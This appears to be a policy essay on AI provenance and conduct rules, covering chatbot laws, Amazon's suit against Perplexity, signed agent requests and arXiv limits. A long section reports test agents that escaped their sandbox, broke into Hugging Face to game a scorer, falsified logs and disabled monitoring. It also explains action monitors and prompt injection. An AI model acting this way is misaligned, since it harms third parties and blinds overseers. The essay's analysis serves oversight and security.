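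The political risk is harder to address in a statute, but California seems to have noticed it. On September 10, 2026, Governor Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. It is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after a chatbot had "coached" him, a word quoted in Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media, AI* (2026). His parents' complaint was about what the chatbot told him, not about confusion over whether it was a machine, so a notice would have been little use.

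SB 1119 repeals SB 243's special provisions for minors, including the three-hour reminder, less than a year after they took effect. From July 2027, operators that admit children will have to do much more, according to Eichen and Leong:

- They must assess the risk of physical, financial and severe psychological harm to children before they release a new chatbot, and submit to independent audits.
- They must switch off the chatbot's long-term memory and push notifications for children by default.
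- If there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, they must alert a linked parent or give the child a direct route to a crisis line.

Unlike a notice, the defaults address what makes a companion hard to leave. They also burden adults, because an operator must either determine each user's age or treat everyone as a child. An adult who refuses to scan their face or show identification could end up with a chatbot that keeps no memory of them. Lecher (2026) notes in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the bills signed that day also limit the length of chatbot sessions.

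Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026) explains that Washington and Oregon passed laws in March 2026 that go beyond SB 243 by regulating how companion chatbots keep users engaged. Tennessee's law is narrower. Since July, it has banned AI systems from presenting themselves as licensed mental health professionals, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). A chatbot that discloses it is an AI can still claim to be a qualified therapist, and that claim is probably more dangerous than claiming to be human.

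### Enforcement

The 2018 law has produced no well-known case. Mondaq's *California's new bot law prohibits use of undeclared bots* explains that the law gives individuals no right to sue, though they may try to bring a claim under the state's unfair competition law. The bot law also exempts online platforms. Whoever brings a case has to prove what the bot's user intended, and someone who can prove an intent to deceive customers could usually sue for the deception itself.

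SB 243 lets people sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, but only if a violation has injured them. A family can point to an injury when an operator had no suicide protocol, but the injury from a missing notice is much less clear if the conversation did no damage. The provenance duty may therefore be enforceable through private lawsuits mainly when there is also a harm. Operators' first annual reports on crisis referrals are not due until after July 1, 2027, so there are no official figures on how often the protocols are used.

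Europe's rule applies whether or not anyone is harmed. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach may complain to the national authority, and the fines are the same as for unmarked AI output. Providers of existing chatbots got no extra time to comply, unlike providers who had to add watermarks. But the better a hidden chatbot imitates a person, the less likely anyone is to complain about it. The Zurich experiment came to light because the researchers themselves wrote to the moderators after months of posting.

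## AI agents on other people's websites: Amazon against Perplexity

AI shopping agents deal mostly with websites, which the EU's disclosure rules do little to help. The duty to mark AI-generated content doesn't cover an agent's clicks, and the chatbot rule protects only people. A website that wants to know when a customer has sent an agent has to find out some other way. Amazon has tried asking Perplexity to identify its agent, blocking the agent and suing the company.

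### An agent in the customer's account

In 2025 the AI start-up Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional agent called the Assistant. The browser runs on the user's own computer. A user who has logged in to Amazon might ask the Assistant for dishwasher tablets. The Assistant then sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site, according to the appeals court's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (Smith, 2026).

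Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive before the launch that it would not allow this. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* quotes the complaint, in which Amazon says that all AI agents must "act transparently" in its store. Amazon also alleges in the complaint that it put up a technical barrier on August 19, 2025, and that within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that let the Assistant back in. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly changed how the Assistant identified itself.

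The dispute centres on the user-agent string, a line of text that a browser sends with each request to identify itself. Perplexity chose not to declare the Assistant in this string. If it had, Amazon could have blocked the Assistant. Amazon wants to know when an agent is visiting largely so that it can refuse it access.

In a letter of October 31, 2025, Amazon (2025) argued that hiding the agent made security risks harder to manage, while Perplexity's terms gave the company broad rights to collect customers' passwords and payment details. Amazon also complained that Comet made shopping worse, for example by not offering to add a product to an existing delivery. According to CX Dive, Perplexity replied that it stores login details securely and that Amazon is more interested in showing people ads and sponsored results. Both companies have money at stake, since Amazon launched its own AI agents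 in 2025.

Perplexity mainly argues that the Assistant acts for the customer and should have the customer's access. In court it compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in an address at checkout, and called it "mere computer software" with no intent of its own. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) quotes a different comparison, that AI assistants "work just like a human assistant", which Perplexity made elsewhere to justify ignoring robots.txt, a file site owners use to tell automated visitors what to leave alone. The user is in charge in both comparisons, but they have different implications, because a shop can turn away a customer's human assistant, who also has to answer for her own mistakes.

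### What the courts decided

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. Under the federal law, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information from it, and caused at least $5,000 of losses in a year. That law regulates conduct, whether or not the intruder uses AI, but Amazon was trying to use it to enforce its own provenance rule.

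Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon an injunction in March 2026, after indicating that the decision was close. She reasoned that the Assistant entered accounts with the customer's permission but without Amazon's. She barred Perplexity from using agents in the protected parts of Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the data it had obtained, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. The order never took effect because the Ninth Circuit paused it about a week later, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports.

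On August 4, three Ninth Circuit judges threw out the injunction. Judge Milan Smith wrote that the hacking law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, and that the Assistant is a tool, not a person. The judges thought Perplexity probably had not used this tool to access Amazon's computers. Only the user's browser exchanges data with Amazon's servers, while Perplexity's servers just receive screenshots and send instructions, so the user is the one who gains access.

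Earlier cases didn't settle the matter. In 2016 the same court held Power Ventures liable for causing messages to go out through its users' Facebook accounts after Facebook told it to stop. In 2022 a lower court refused to apply the law to a browser extension that only recorded data Facebook had already sent to the user. The Assistant does more than record data, but Perplexity's own machines never contact Amazon directly.

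Smith relied partly on the principle that courts read ambiguous criminal laws in the defendant's favour. He also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make its customers criminals for helping Perplexity to break in. EFF, a digital rights group that had filed a brief in the case, said the result was right both legally and technically.

Amazon's evidence of harm was thin. It said the Assistant might not pick the best price or delivery option, but Smith found this harm abstract. He thought it just as unclear how far customers would hold the Assistant responsible, since they had chosen to use it. Its expert described security risks, but only one of his examples involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon. Chesney had found the $5,000 in losses partly in the hours that Amazon's staff spent building tools to detect and block Comet. In other words, some of the damage was the cost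 of enforcing the ban. (The appeals court did not rule on whether such costs count.)

The decision covers only the meaning of "access" in the two hacking laws, on the facts then before the court. It leaves other claims open, and Smith noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the Assistant "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on September 10.

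The case is now back in the district court. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21, which relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals judges. The previous evening, Amazon had started to block Muse, a new agent from Meta. Customers who sent Muse to shop saw a message saying that using an unauthorised agent violates the conditions they agreed to. Those conditions bind Amazon's customers, so they are awkward to use against Perplexity or Meta.

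Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself and seems to capture customers' login details. Meta had said at the launch that Muse can't see passwords. Meta had also refused a request to remove Amazon from the service, so Amazon probably would not have been satisfied if Muse had only identified itself. Amazon's spokesperson said agents should "respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate", just as food delivery apps should with restaurants.

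### Three ways to identify an agent

A user-agent string is the simplest way to identify an agent, but anyone can send any string. Sites also use the string to decide how to display a page, so an agent built on an ordinary browser has an innocent reason to send that browser's string. Some agent companies publish the ranges of internet addresses their agents use, so a site can check the string against them. But many companies rent their computers from cloud providers, which makes it hard to tell which company is using an address.

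Signed requests are harder to fake. The agent attaches a cryptographic signature to each request, and the site checks it against a key that the agent's operator has published.

Agent IDs would go further. Chan (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, proposes giving an identifier to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, much as a registration number identifies a single Boeing 747. A party about to deal with the system could look up information attached to the ID. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that this information might include safety documents or certifications, and that an ID could link an agent to any sub-agents it creates. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposes that the identifier link each action to the agent's user, the developer and the company that deployed the agent.

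| Method | What it identifies | Can someone else fake it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User-agent string | Whatever the sender writes, usually a browser or a company's bot | Easily |
| Signed request | Someone who holds a key published at a particular web address | Not without the key |
| Agent ID | One running copy of an agent, perhaps with its user and developer | Depends on the design, and thieves could steal a real ID |

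### One signed request, step by step

Engineers are developing a common format for signed requests under the name Web Bot Auth. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe how it works. Suppose that a user asks an agent to find a pair of shoes:

1. In advance, the company that runs the agent creates a pair of matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a fixed web address.
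2. Before the agent asks the shop for a page, it signs a short set of facts with the private key. These include the shop's domain name, the address of the public key, and the times when the signature starts and expires. The signature and these facts travel with the request.
3. The shop gets the public key from that address, or uses a saved copy. It checks that the key matches the signature, that the signature names this shop and that it hasn't expired.
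4. If everything matches, the shop applies its own policy for that address. It may serve the page, limit how many requests it accepts, or refuse.

The shop learns that the request came from someone who holds a key published at that address. It can link the request to earlier ones from the same address, so an agent can build a good or bad record. But the signature doesn't show who operates the agent, who the human user is, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the purchase.

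The shop can learn very little from an unsigned request, because it could come from a person or from an agent that doesn't sign. Missing metadata on a photograph is uninformative for the same reason. Meunier and Major acknowledge that their protocol is for honest clients that want sites to recognise them.

The two engineers work for Cloudflare and Google. Cloudflare sells websites protection against bots, so it would benefit if sites came to expect signatures. In July the proposal was still an individual draft with no formal standing at the IETF, which sets internet standards. Meunier and Major published a revised version in August. The proposal builds on a general method for signing web requests that is already a standard.

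### What agents disclosed at the end of 2025

Few agents were identifying themselves when Staufer and colleagues surveyed 30 of the most prominent ones. Their sample, which describes the market as of December 31, 2025, contains 12 chat applications, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms for automating office work:

- For 21 of the 30, they found no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that they were dealing with an AI.
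- Seven published stable user-agent strings and internet address ranges that a site could check.
- Six presented themselves to sites much as an ordinary Chrome browser does.
- One, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests.

The researchers read public documents and wrote to the developers, but did not test what the agents sent. An agent could disclose itself even if its developer hadn't documented this, so 21 is better read as an upper limit on how many did not disclose themselves. Only four developers replied with substantive comments. The survey is almost a year old, and it left out small and specialised agents, which may behave differently.

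On the office platforms, the developer usually leaves disclosure to the business that sets up the agent. Sixteen of the 30 agents had no clear public statement about how they treat websites, including whether they follow robots.txt. A site that wanted to admit only well-behaved agents would have had little information for identifying them.

### Judging visitors by what they do

A site can instead apply the same rules to every visitor. It can limit how many pages an account requests per minute or how many concert tickets one customer buys, refuse stolen cards, and lock out anyone who enters an account without its owner's permission. These rules stop human ticket touts as well as bots, and agents don't have to declare anything. They would also have allowed the order for dishwasher tablets, since the customer asked for them and paid with her own card.

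(Much of what companies call bot detection isn't a conduct rule in this sense. If a site studies how a visitor behaves in order to guess whether it is a machine, and then blocks machines, it is still enforcing a provenance rule, with the same risk of false positives as an AI detector.)

Agents make conduct rules harder to set. Suppose a million people check the price of a games console once a day. If each instead has an agent that checks every ten minutes, the shop gets 144 million requests a day instead of one million, although no account sends more than six an hour. A limit strict enough to control this would also stop a person who opens seven pages in an hour while comparing products. If the agents identified themselves, the shop could set a limit for them alone.

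Some precautions are also useful only before anything has gone wrong. Browser agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an agent treats text on a web page as an instruction. A fake product review, for example, might contain an instruction to buy something else. Security researchers found several such weaknesses in Comet in 2025, according to Staufer and colleagues, though Perplexity says it has dealt with the risks that Amazon raised. If a shop knew that an agent was at the checkout, it could ask the customer to confirm the purchase herself. Otherwise, it would have to add that step for every customer.

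### Why an honest agent might stay silent

Identification works only if makers have a reason to declare their agents, and a site that blocks every declared agent removes that reason. Suppose each completed purchase is worth $1 to an agent's maker, and a shop recognises and blocks 30% of purchase attempts by undeclared agents (both figures are invented). Out of 1,000 attempts, an undeclared agent completes 700 and earns its maker $700. If the shop blocks every declared agent, a declared agent earns its maker nothing, and its users will probably switch to a competitor that works.

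The maker earns more by declaring its agent if the shop admits more than 70% of declared attempts. A penalty for hiding would lower that threshold. If the maker had to pay $2 for each undeclared attempt that the shop recognised, the undeclared agent would earn $700 minus $600, or $100, and the shop would need to admit just over 10% of declared attempts. If the shop still admitted none, declaring would earn nothing, and the penalty would have to exceed $2.33 for the maker to prefer it.

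Amazon's lawsuit partly tries to create such a penalty. Under the Ninth Circuit's ruling, the hacking laws probably don't provide one, at least for an agent that works like the Assistant, and the contract claims haven't been tested yet. A total ban also makes the information Amazon says it needs less reliable, because it gives the makers of harmless agents a reason to stop declaring them. If they do, Amazon's security staff will find it harder to tell a shopper's assistant from a fraudster's bot.

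An agent that declares itself may put its user at a disadvantage, even on sites that allow agents. Meunier and Major list different service levels for humans and automated traffic as one reason for identification. A site might give agents a faster, simpler page, or it might give their users worse offers.

Yet OpenAI signs ChatGPT Agent's requests. One likely reason is that it also offers a checkout inside ChatGPT, which depends on retailers' cooperation. Such a company has more to lose by hiding its agent's identity than a start-up that no retailer has agreed to work with.

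Sites could strengthen the incentive to declare an agent by promising to admit declared agents that behave well. This would suit a shop that earns its money only from sales better than it would suit Amazon, because even a perfectly behaved agent skips the personalised parts of Amazon's pages and doesn't look at advertisements. Whether lost advertising is a harm the law should prevent is a question about competition, and verifying an agent's signature doesn't settle it. Smith, at least, thought banning the Assistant would "impair consumer choice".

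### Someone to hold responsible

The best argument for identification is that it gives a site someone to hold responsible. A conduct rule can stop a bad order, but it doesn't show which company's software placed it.

Suppose a store gets a million orders a day and complaints about 1% of them, or 10,000. One agent places 5,000 of the orders. A bad update makes it choose the wrong item in 1,000 of them, each on a different customer's account. The store's complaints rise to about 11,000, which it could mistake for normal variation, and each faulty order looks like an ordinary customer's mistake. If the agent identified itself, the store would see the complaint rate for that agent's orders jump from 1% to about 21%. It could suspend that agent, leave all other customers alone, and ask the company behind the agent to fix the fault and pay for the returns.

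*Infrastructure for AI Agents* compares this to process IDs on a computer, which let an operating system monitor or restrict one program without shutting down the rest. A company that runs its own agents can already keep such records internally, but an outside website receives only the information in the request.

IDs have drawbacks too. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that attackers could use them to target particular agents and their users. It also says that a site could easily require IDs if it dealt only with agents, but less easily if it also served people. A shop can't refuse every visitor without an ID, because most of its human customers don't have one.

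Even a perfect identifier would only help the site find someone, not settle what that person legally owes. A signed request can be traced to a web address, so somebody would need to keep a register linking addresses to companies a court can reach. The Ninth Circuit treated the customer as the one who enters Amazon's computers, but left open whether Perplexity might be liable in other ways for what the Assistant does there. If courts extended that reasoning to faulty purchases, the customer could end up paying for mistakes in software she can't inspect.

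## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face and the monitoring of agents' actions

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Perplexity's Assistant had been running errands for customers who knew about it, but nobody had asked these agents to access Hugging Face. OpenAI did not learn what they had done until a week after the attack ended.

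### What the agents were doing

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each received a piece of software with a known weakness and had to use that weakness to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. OpenAI ran the test in sandboxes, computing environments meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other. It also ran the models without some of the safeguards used in its public products, to measure the models' full ability.

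Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to the technical report that OpenAI published in August, the 898 tasks include 198 that no model has ever solved. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, and some began leaving each other messages on a shared internal server. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93% were among those 198.

The best outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR found that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI's report did not give the number of attackers, but the company accepts METR's figure, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 95% of the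 agents involved were copies of one unreleased research model.

The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face to learn how OpenAI scored the test. They had already worked out how to produce the flags, but in their written reasoning they assumed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail any agent that had obtained its flag improperly. They searched Hugging Face for clues about this scorer so they could get around it, but OpenAI had never included such a check.

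Their reasoning also shows that they recognised that the attack was outside their task. One agent called it malicious and did not take part. But of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

OpenAI set the dates that METR could investigate, agreed on the questions with METR in advance, and could redact non-public information. The investigators spent six days on site and relied on AI to read most of the records, so the counts are approximate. However, OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate the figures, because they were embarrassing to the company.

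### The warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 26 | Reached the internet without permission during training | Around this time, one internal team noticed the message board and the internet access |
| June 27 | Scanned OpenAI's research network | Traced an alert to the hacking test, and decided not to stop it |
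| July 5 | Had taken administrator control of a shared server, which then failed | Took the server offline, repaired its defences and resumed testing on July 7 |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| July 19 | Broke into more of OpenAI's own systems | Received an alert, and began to stop the test about five and a half hours later |
| July 20 | | Linked the agents to the attack on Hugging Face |

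Everyone who handled these alerts knew that the test subjects were AI. A provenance rule would have flagged every action in the test, harmless or not, without giving them any new information. Knowing the source may have reassured the responders on June 27, since scanning a network is normal in a hacking test, though OpenAI doesn't explain the responders' decision. They needed to ask whether the agents were still attacking only their assigned targets, and what might happen if they were not.

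The answer to the first part was clear by July 5. OpenAI repaired the server but let the same kind of agent continue two days later. The company says its incident response leaders did not know about the message board at the time, or see why it mattered. It concedes that some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

### What Hugging Face needed to know

Hugging Face caught the intrusion with software that looks for unusual activity and uses a language model to separate real alarms from false ones. The company cut off the attackers on July 13, closed the weaknesses they had used and replaced the stolen credentials. It could do all this without knowing who or what had attacked it.

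Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, correctly attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents. The company had inferred this from the attack's pattern of thousands of small actions spread over many short-lived sandboxes. But it did not know which model was behind them, or who was running it.

The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. The two companies connected the attack to the agents on July 20. OpenAI's staff had found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had replaced two of them after the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

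That week mattered because the agents were still running. If Hugging Face had been able to name their owner on July 13, OpenAI could have stopped the test before the agents broke into more of OpenAI's own systems on July 19. Agent IDs or signed requests would probably not have helped, because the agents used other people's credentials. The companies identified the agents by comparing evidence.

A check on consequences also hindered Hugging Face's own investigation. When the company asked commercial AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events from the attack, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model on its own computers. The material was dangerous, but the victim had submitted it. An attacker and an investigator may submit exactly the same text, so filtering it correctly requires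 information about who sent it.

### The Medicare portal

Another OpenAI agent had already broken into a government system in Australia. OpenAI's researchers had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine. On June 19, after failing to get non-public data from one agency, it hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that investigators have found no sign that it accessed personal information.

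Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents released in parliament. News of the breach took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office:

- OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, up to 54 days after it happened. The team found it while reviewing billions of past agent runs.
- OpenAI took at least another 29 days to tell Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. It did so on September 10, in an email to an inbox for tip-offs from the public.
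- The government took the other nine days. Nobody at the agency noticed the email until the following afternoon, and staff then had to confirm that the weakness was real.

A law requiring companies to report such a breach within three days of finding it would have cut the second delay from 29 days to three. A designated government contact might have shortened the third. Neither would have shortened the first and longest delay, because a company can't report a breach it hasn't noticed.

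The files seem to have been of little value, but anyone else could have used the weakness in the portal before the agency fixed it. The agency could not fix it until somebody pointed it out, and the repair did not depend on whether the first intruder was a person or an AI.

The origin of a break-in does matter for deciding who should have to report it. Data breach laws usually put that duty on the organisation that lost the data, because intruders don't report themselves. When the intruder is a company's own agent, the company has a record of what the agent did and may be the only one that knows about the break-in. This is a good reason to give AI developers a separate reporting duty. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese ordered an urgent review of how Australia handles such incidents, and his government plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

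U.S. Representative Greg Casar called for mandatory disclosure of security incidents soon after the Hugging Face attack became public (The National, 2026). In their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), dated August 4, state attorneys general instead demanded all records of earlier intrusions by any OpenAI model or agent. That would cover the Medicare breach, but such a demand works only if the company has already found the incident and officials think to ask. METR wants companies to log such incidents routinely and have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

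### What an action monitor sees and decides

An action monitor is a person or program that reviews what an agent does and flags or blocks harmful actions. A typical one works like this:

1. The agent proposes an action, such as logging in to a website with a password it has found.
2. The monitor receives the proposed action, usually with the agent's instructions and some of its earlier steps. Some monitors also see its chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works.
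3. The monitor judges whether the action is within the agent's instructions and whether it could do damage.
4. It lets the action go ahead, blocks it or asks a person. If the danger is serious, it may alert staff who can shut the agent down.

Some monitors check an agent's actions only after it has taken them. They can't prevent the first action, but they may still prevent the next one.

This monitoring checks consequences, but a company uses provenance to decide where to apply it. The company can monitor its agents this closely because it knows which programs are agents and can see inside them, whereas Hugging Face saw only what arrived at its own servers.

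OpenAI had both kinds of monitor but was not using them on this test. In one of its coding products, a second model reviews any action that needs special permission before the agent can take it. OpenAI says that in early experiments this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it checked. OpenAI also says that its current system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

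Those claims are plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made the claims after studying the incident, and it does not say how often the same monitors raise false alarms. The alerts on June 27 and July 5 also reached people, who then let the tests continue. OpenAI's new rule for serious alerts may therefore matter more than the software. Staff are now expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, whereas in June the agents kept running unless someone decided to stop them.

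Australia's cyber security agency similarly suggests that organisations using agents have live monitoring, alerts, logs and a way to interrupt an agent (ASD, 2026).

### Why harmful actions are hard to recognise

In the first message on the board, on May 12, an agent asked whether another agent had a missing file. A monitor that judged this action alone would have had little reason to block it. Two months later, agents were using a similar board to coordinate an attack. On July 10, one of them found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them for the others. Reading a public dataset is harmless, but the break-in followed the next day, carried out partly by other agents. An expert quoted in Scimex's *Expert Reaction* concludes that overseers have to judge the whole course of an agent's actions, because a single output can't reveal a danger that builds up over many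 steps.

Even one agent's full record may not make it obvious that agents are working together, a worry raised by a commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*. An employee responsible for hundreds of agents would mostly read summaries written by other models, and a summary could leave out an important detail.

An agent's intent is just as hard to judge. Legitimate work in a hacking test looks like an attack, and OpenAI notes that in many tasks a clever shortcut is what the user wants. These agents were trying to pass a test and showed little sign of wanting to hurt Hugging Face, so a monitor looking for malice could have missed them. It is better to check whether an agent has permission to use the system it is accessing, which a monitor can often do without working out the agent's motive.

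Waiting for more evidence makes the judgement easier but leaves less time to act on it. Suppose that a company runs 20,000 agents and each takes 500 actions, which makes ten million actions in all. If a monitor wrongly flags one harmless action in 10,000, staff face about 1,000 false alarms. At half an hour each, they need 500 hours to check them. If the monitor instead judges each complete run, and wrongly flags one in 1,000, there are only about 20 false alarms and ten hours of checking. But by then a harmful run has finished. (The numbers are invented, though METR says that OpenAI did launch tens of thousands of agents in these experiments.)

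AI reviewers reduce the labour but make mistakes of their own. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a small part in the attack, to read the records. One record showed an agent using stolen credentials to propose a change to Hugging Face's private code, with a misleading description. The AI reviewer's account did not make clear that this was malicious. A second AI reviewer flagged the first account as possibly overstating the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change. METR found no evidence that either reviewer was lying.

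The record may also be wrong. METR found small false entries in about 7% of the records it reviewed, which agents had created as experiments. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors rely on. The two findings are hard to reconcile. METR also could not rule out that it had missed subtler changes.

### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI disclosed in early October 2026 that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

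An agent's reason for switching off a monitor matters less to an overseer than the result. The company can no longer see what the agent is doing, whether the agent wanted to escape notice or the monitor was just in its way. Companies therefore need to keep monitors where the agents being watched can't change them, and to treat it as a warning when a monitor stops reporting.

Monitoring may also get harder as models improve. About a month after that disclosure, OpenAI published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. A monitor that works well on today's agents may therefore miss what later agents do, so companies would have to keep testing it.

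### The case for ordinary security

Restricting access works against both people and AI agents. OpenAI concludes from the July attack that groups of agents make attackers much more capable but don't change the basic principles of security, and that measures such as limited access and isolation "remain as vital as ever".

Basic security measures apply whether the attacker is a human or an AI. An organisation fixes known weaknesses, cancels leaked passwords, gives each account only the access it needs and separates its systems so that one break-in doesn't open everything. It doesn't have to detect AI to do this, so it can't wrongly accuse a human or miss an agent that looks human. Most of what Hugging Face did after the attack was of this kind. It fixed the weaknesses, replaced credentials and changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

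The same measures would have made the July attack harder. The 14 credentials were in a public dataset, where anyone could have used them. OpenAI had also given many of its agents the same shared login to the server where they set up their first message board. But the agents also used weaknesses that nobody had known about. An organisation cannot fix those in advance and can only limit how far an intruder gets. OpenAI therefore recommends several independent defences for each purpose, so that agents that break one still have to get past the others.

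### What is different about agents

AI agents differ from human intruders in several ways that might justify separate rules, including speed. In under 13 hours, over a weekend, the agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face server to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. A security team that waits until Monday to read its alerts may be adequate against a slow human intruder, but not against agents this fast.

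Copies of a model also work together more easily than human criminals do. When one agent found a way to make a Hugging Face server reveal private data and another had confirmed it, hundreds more stopped what they were doing and joined in. Some agents risked failing their own tests to collect information for the rest. Human gangs share discoveries too, but they have to recruit people, pay them and worry about informers. If a company asked 700 employees to break into another firm, some would surely refuse and a few would call the police. Copies of one model tend to share its faults, so a single flaw can make hundreds of agents misbehave at once.

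The shared origin also lets a developer stop the agents by shutting down the model they run on. By July 25, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack. Police have no equivalent way to stop a human gang. But this remedy works only if someone knows which model is responsible and its developer controls every copy. If the agents had been running on an open-weight model, its developer could not have shut down every copy.

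These differences are a reason to require developers to isolate powerful agents, monitor them and report what they do. The requirements would apply because the actor is an AI, before anyone had proved harm, but their purpose would be to prevent harmful actions, not to label actions as an AI's. They would do little about a criminal who runs agents on his own computers and doesn't report what they do, so potential victims would still need ordinary security.

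### California's suit against OpenAI

A developer can also be taken to court. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack. Boone reports that Bonta alleges OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about safety. Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

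Bonta accuses OpenAI of public nuisance and deception, neither of which is specific to AI. A state might bring the same nuisance claim against a factory that endangers its neighbours. A hacking claim would have been harder to support, because the federal hacking law requires intentional access and OpenAI says it never intended the attack. In Amazon's case against Perplexity, judges could treat the customer as the person using the agent. Here there was no such customer, because OpenAI had built the agents, given them their task and run them on its own systems.

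The outcome of the suit will probably depend largely on whether OpenAI should have foreseen the attack. The state calls it "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The events of June 27 and July 5 help the state's case, since staff had already seen agents go beyond the test and take over a server. In OpenAI's favour, nobody had previously recorded an attack by a group of agents acting without authorisation. A company spokesperson said that the suit singles out OpenAI for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since.

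Those reports have also helped the state. Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's October disclosure about agents that disabled monitoring. A company that expects its disclosures to be used as evidence against it has a reason to investigate and publish less. METR says that, while drafting its report, it considered whether the report might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators. Legislators could weaken companies' incentive to hold back by making reports compulsory and punishing concealment more heavily than the incident itself.

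## arXiv and open-source projects facing a flood of AI submissions

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI could read its agents' reasoning, but volunteers who screen scientific papers or proposed software changes see only the finished work. AI tools also let people submit far more than these volunteers can read. Some gatekeepers refuse work because an AI made it, some penalize people for submitting work that shows nobody checked it, and some limit how much anyone may submit.

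### Four new restrictions at arXiv

arXiv is the world's largest server for preprints, papers that researchers share before peer review. It has never banned AI-assisted papers. Authors must report significant use of generative AI and take full responsibility for what they submit. Volunteer moderators then check that each submission is original research of interest to its field, though they don't review it as a journal would. In the space of a year, arXiv added four restrictions:

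| Date | Restriction | Whom it affects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | Computer science surveys and position papers must pass peer review elsewhere first | Anyone who writes one, with or without AI |
| January 2026 | First-time submitters need an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field | Newcomers |
| May 2026 | A one-year ban for clear evidence that authors did not check AI output | Careless users of AI |
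| October 2026 | Two submissions a month, and three active at a time | Everyone |

arXiv's restriction on surveys, announced in *Attention Authors* (2025), uses a paper's type as a stand-in for its origin. arXiv blamed low-effort articles written by language models, according to Gault (2026), but a scholar who spends a year on a survey now has to wait for a journal to accept it too. The Decoder reported that arXiv said it had never officially accepted surveys, and that moderators had let them in at their discretion. The endorsement rule was a response to fraud and replaced a system in which an academic email address was enough, according to Library Learning Space (2026). The new rule is probably hardest on honest researchers who don't know anyone in their field.

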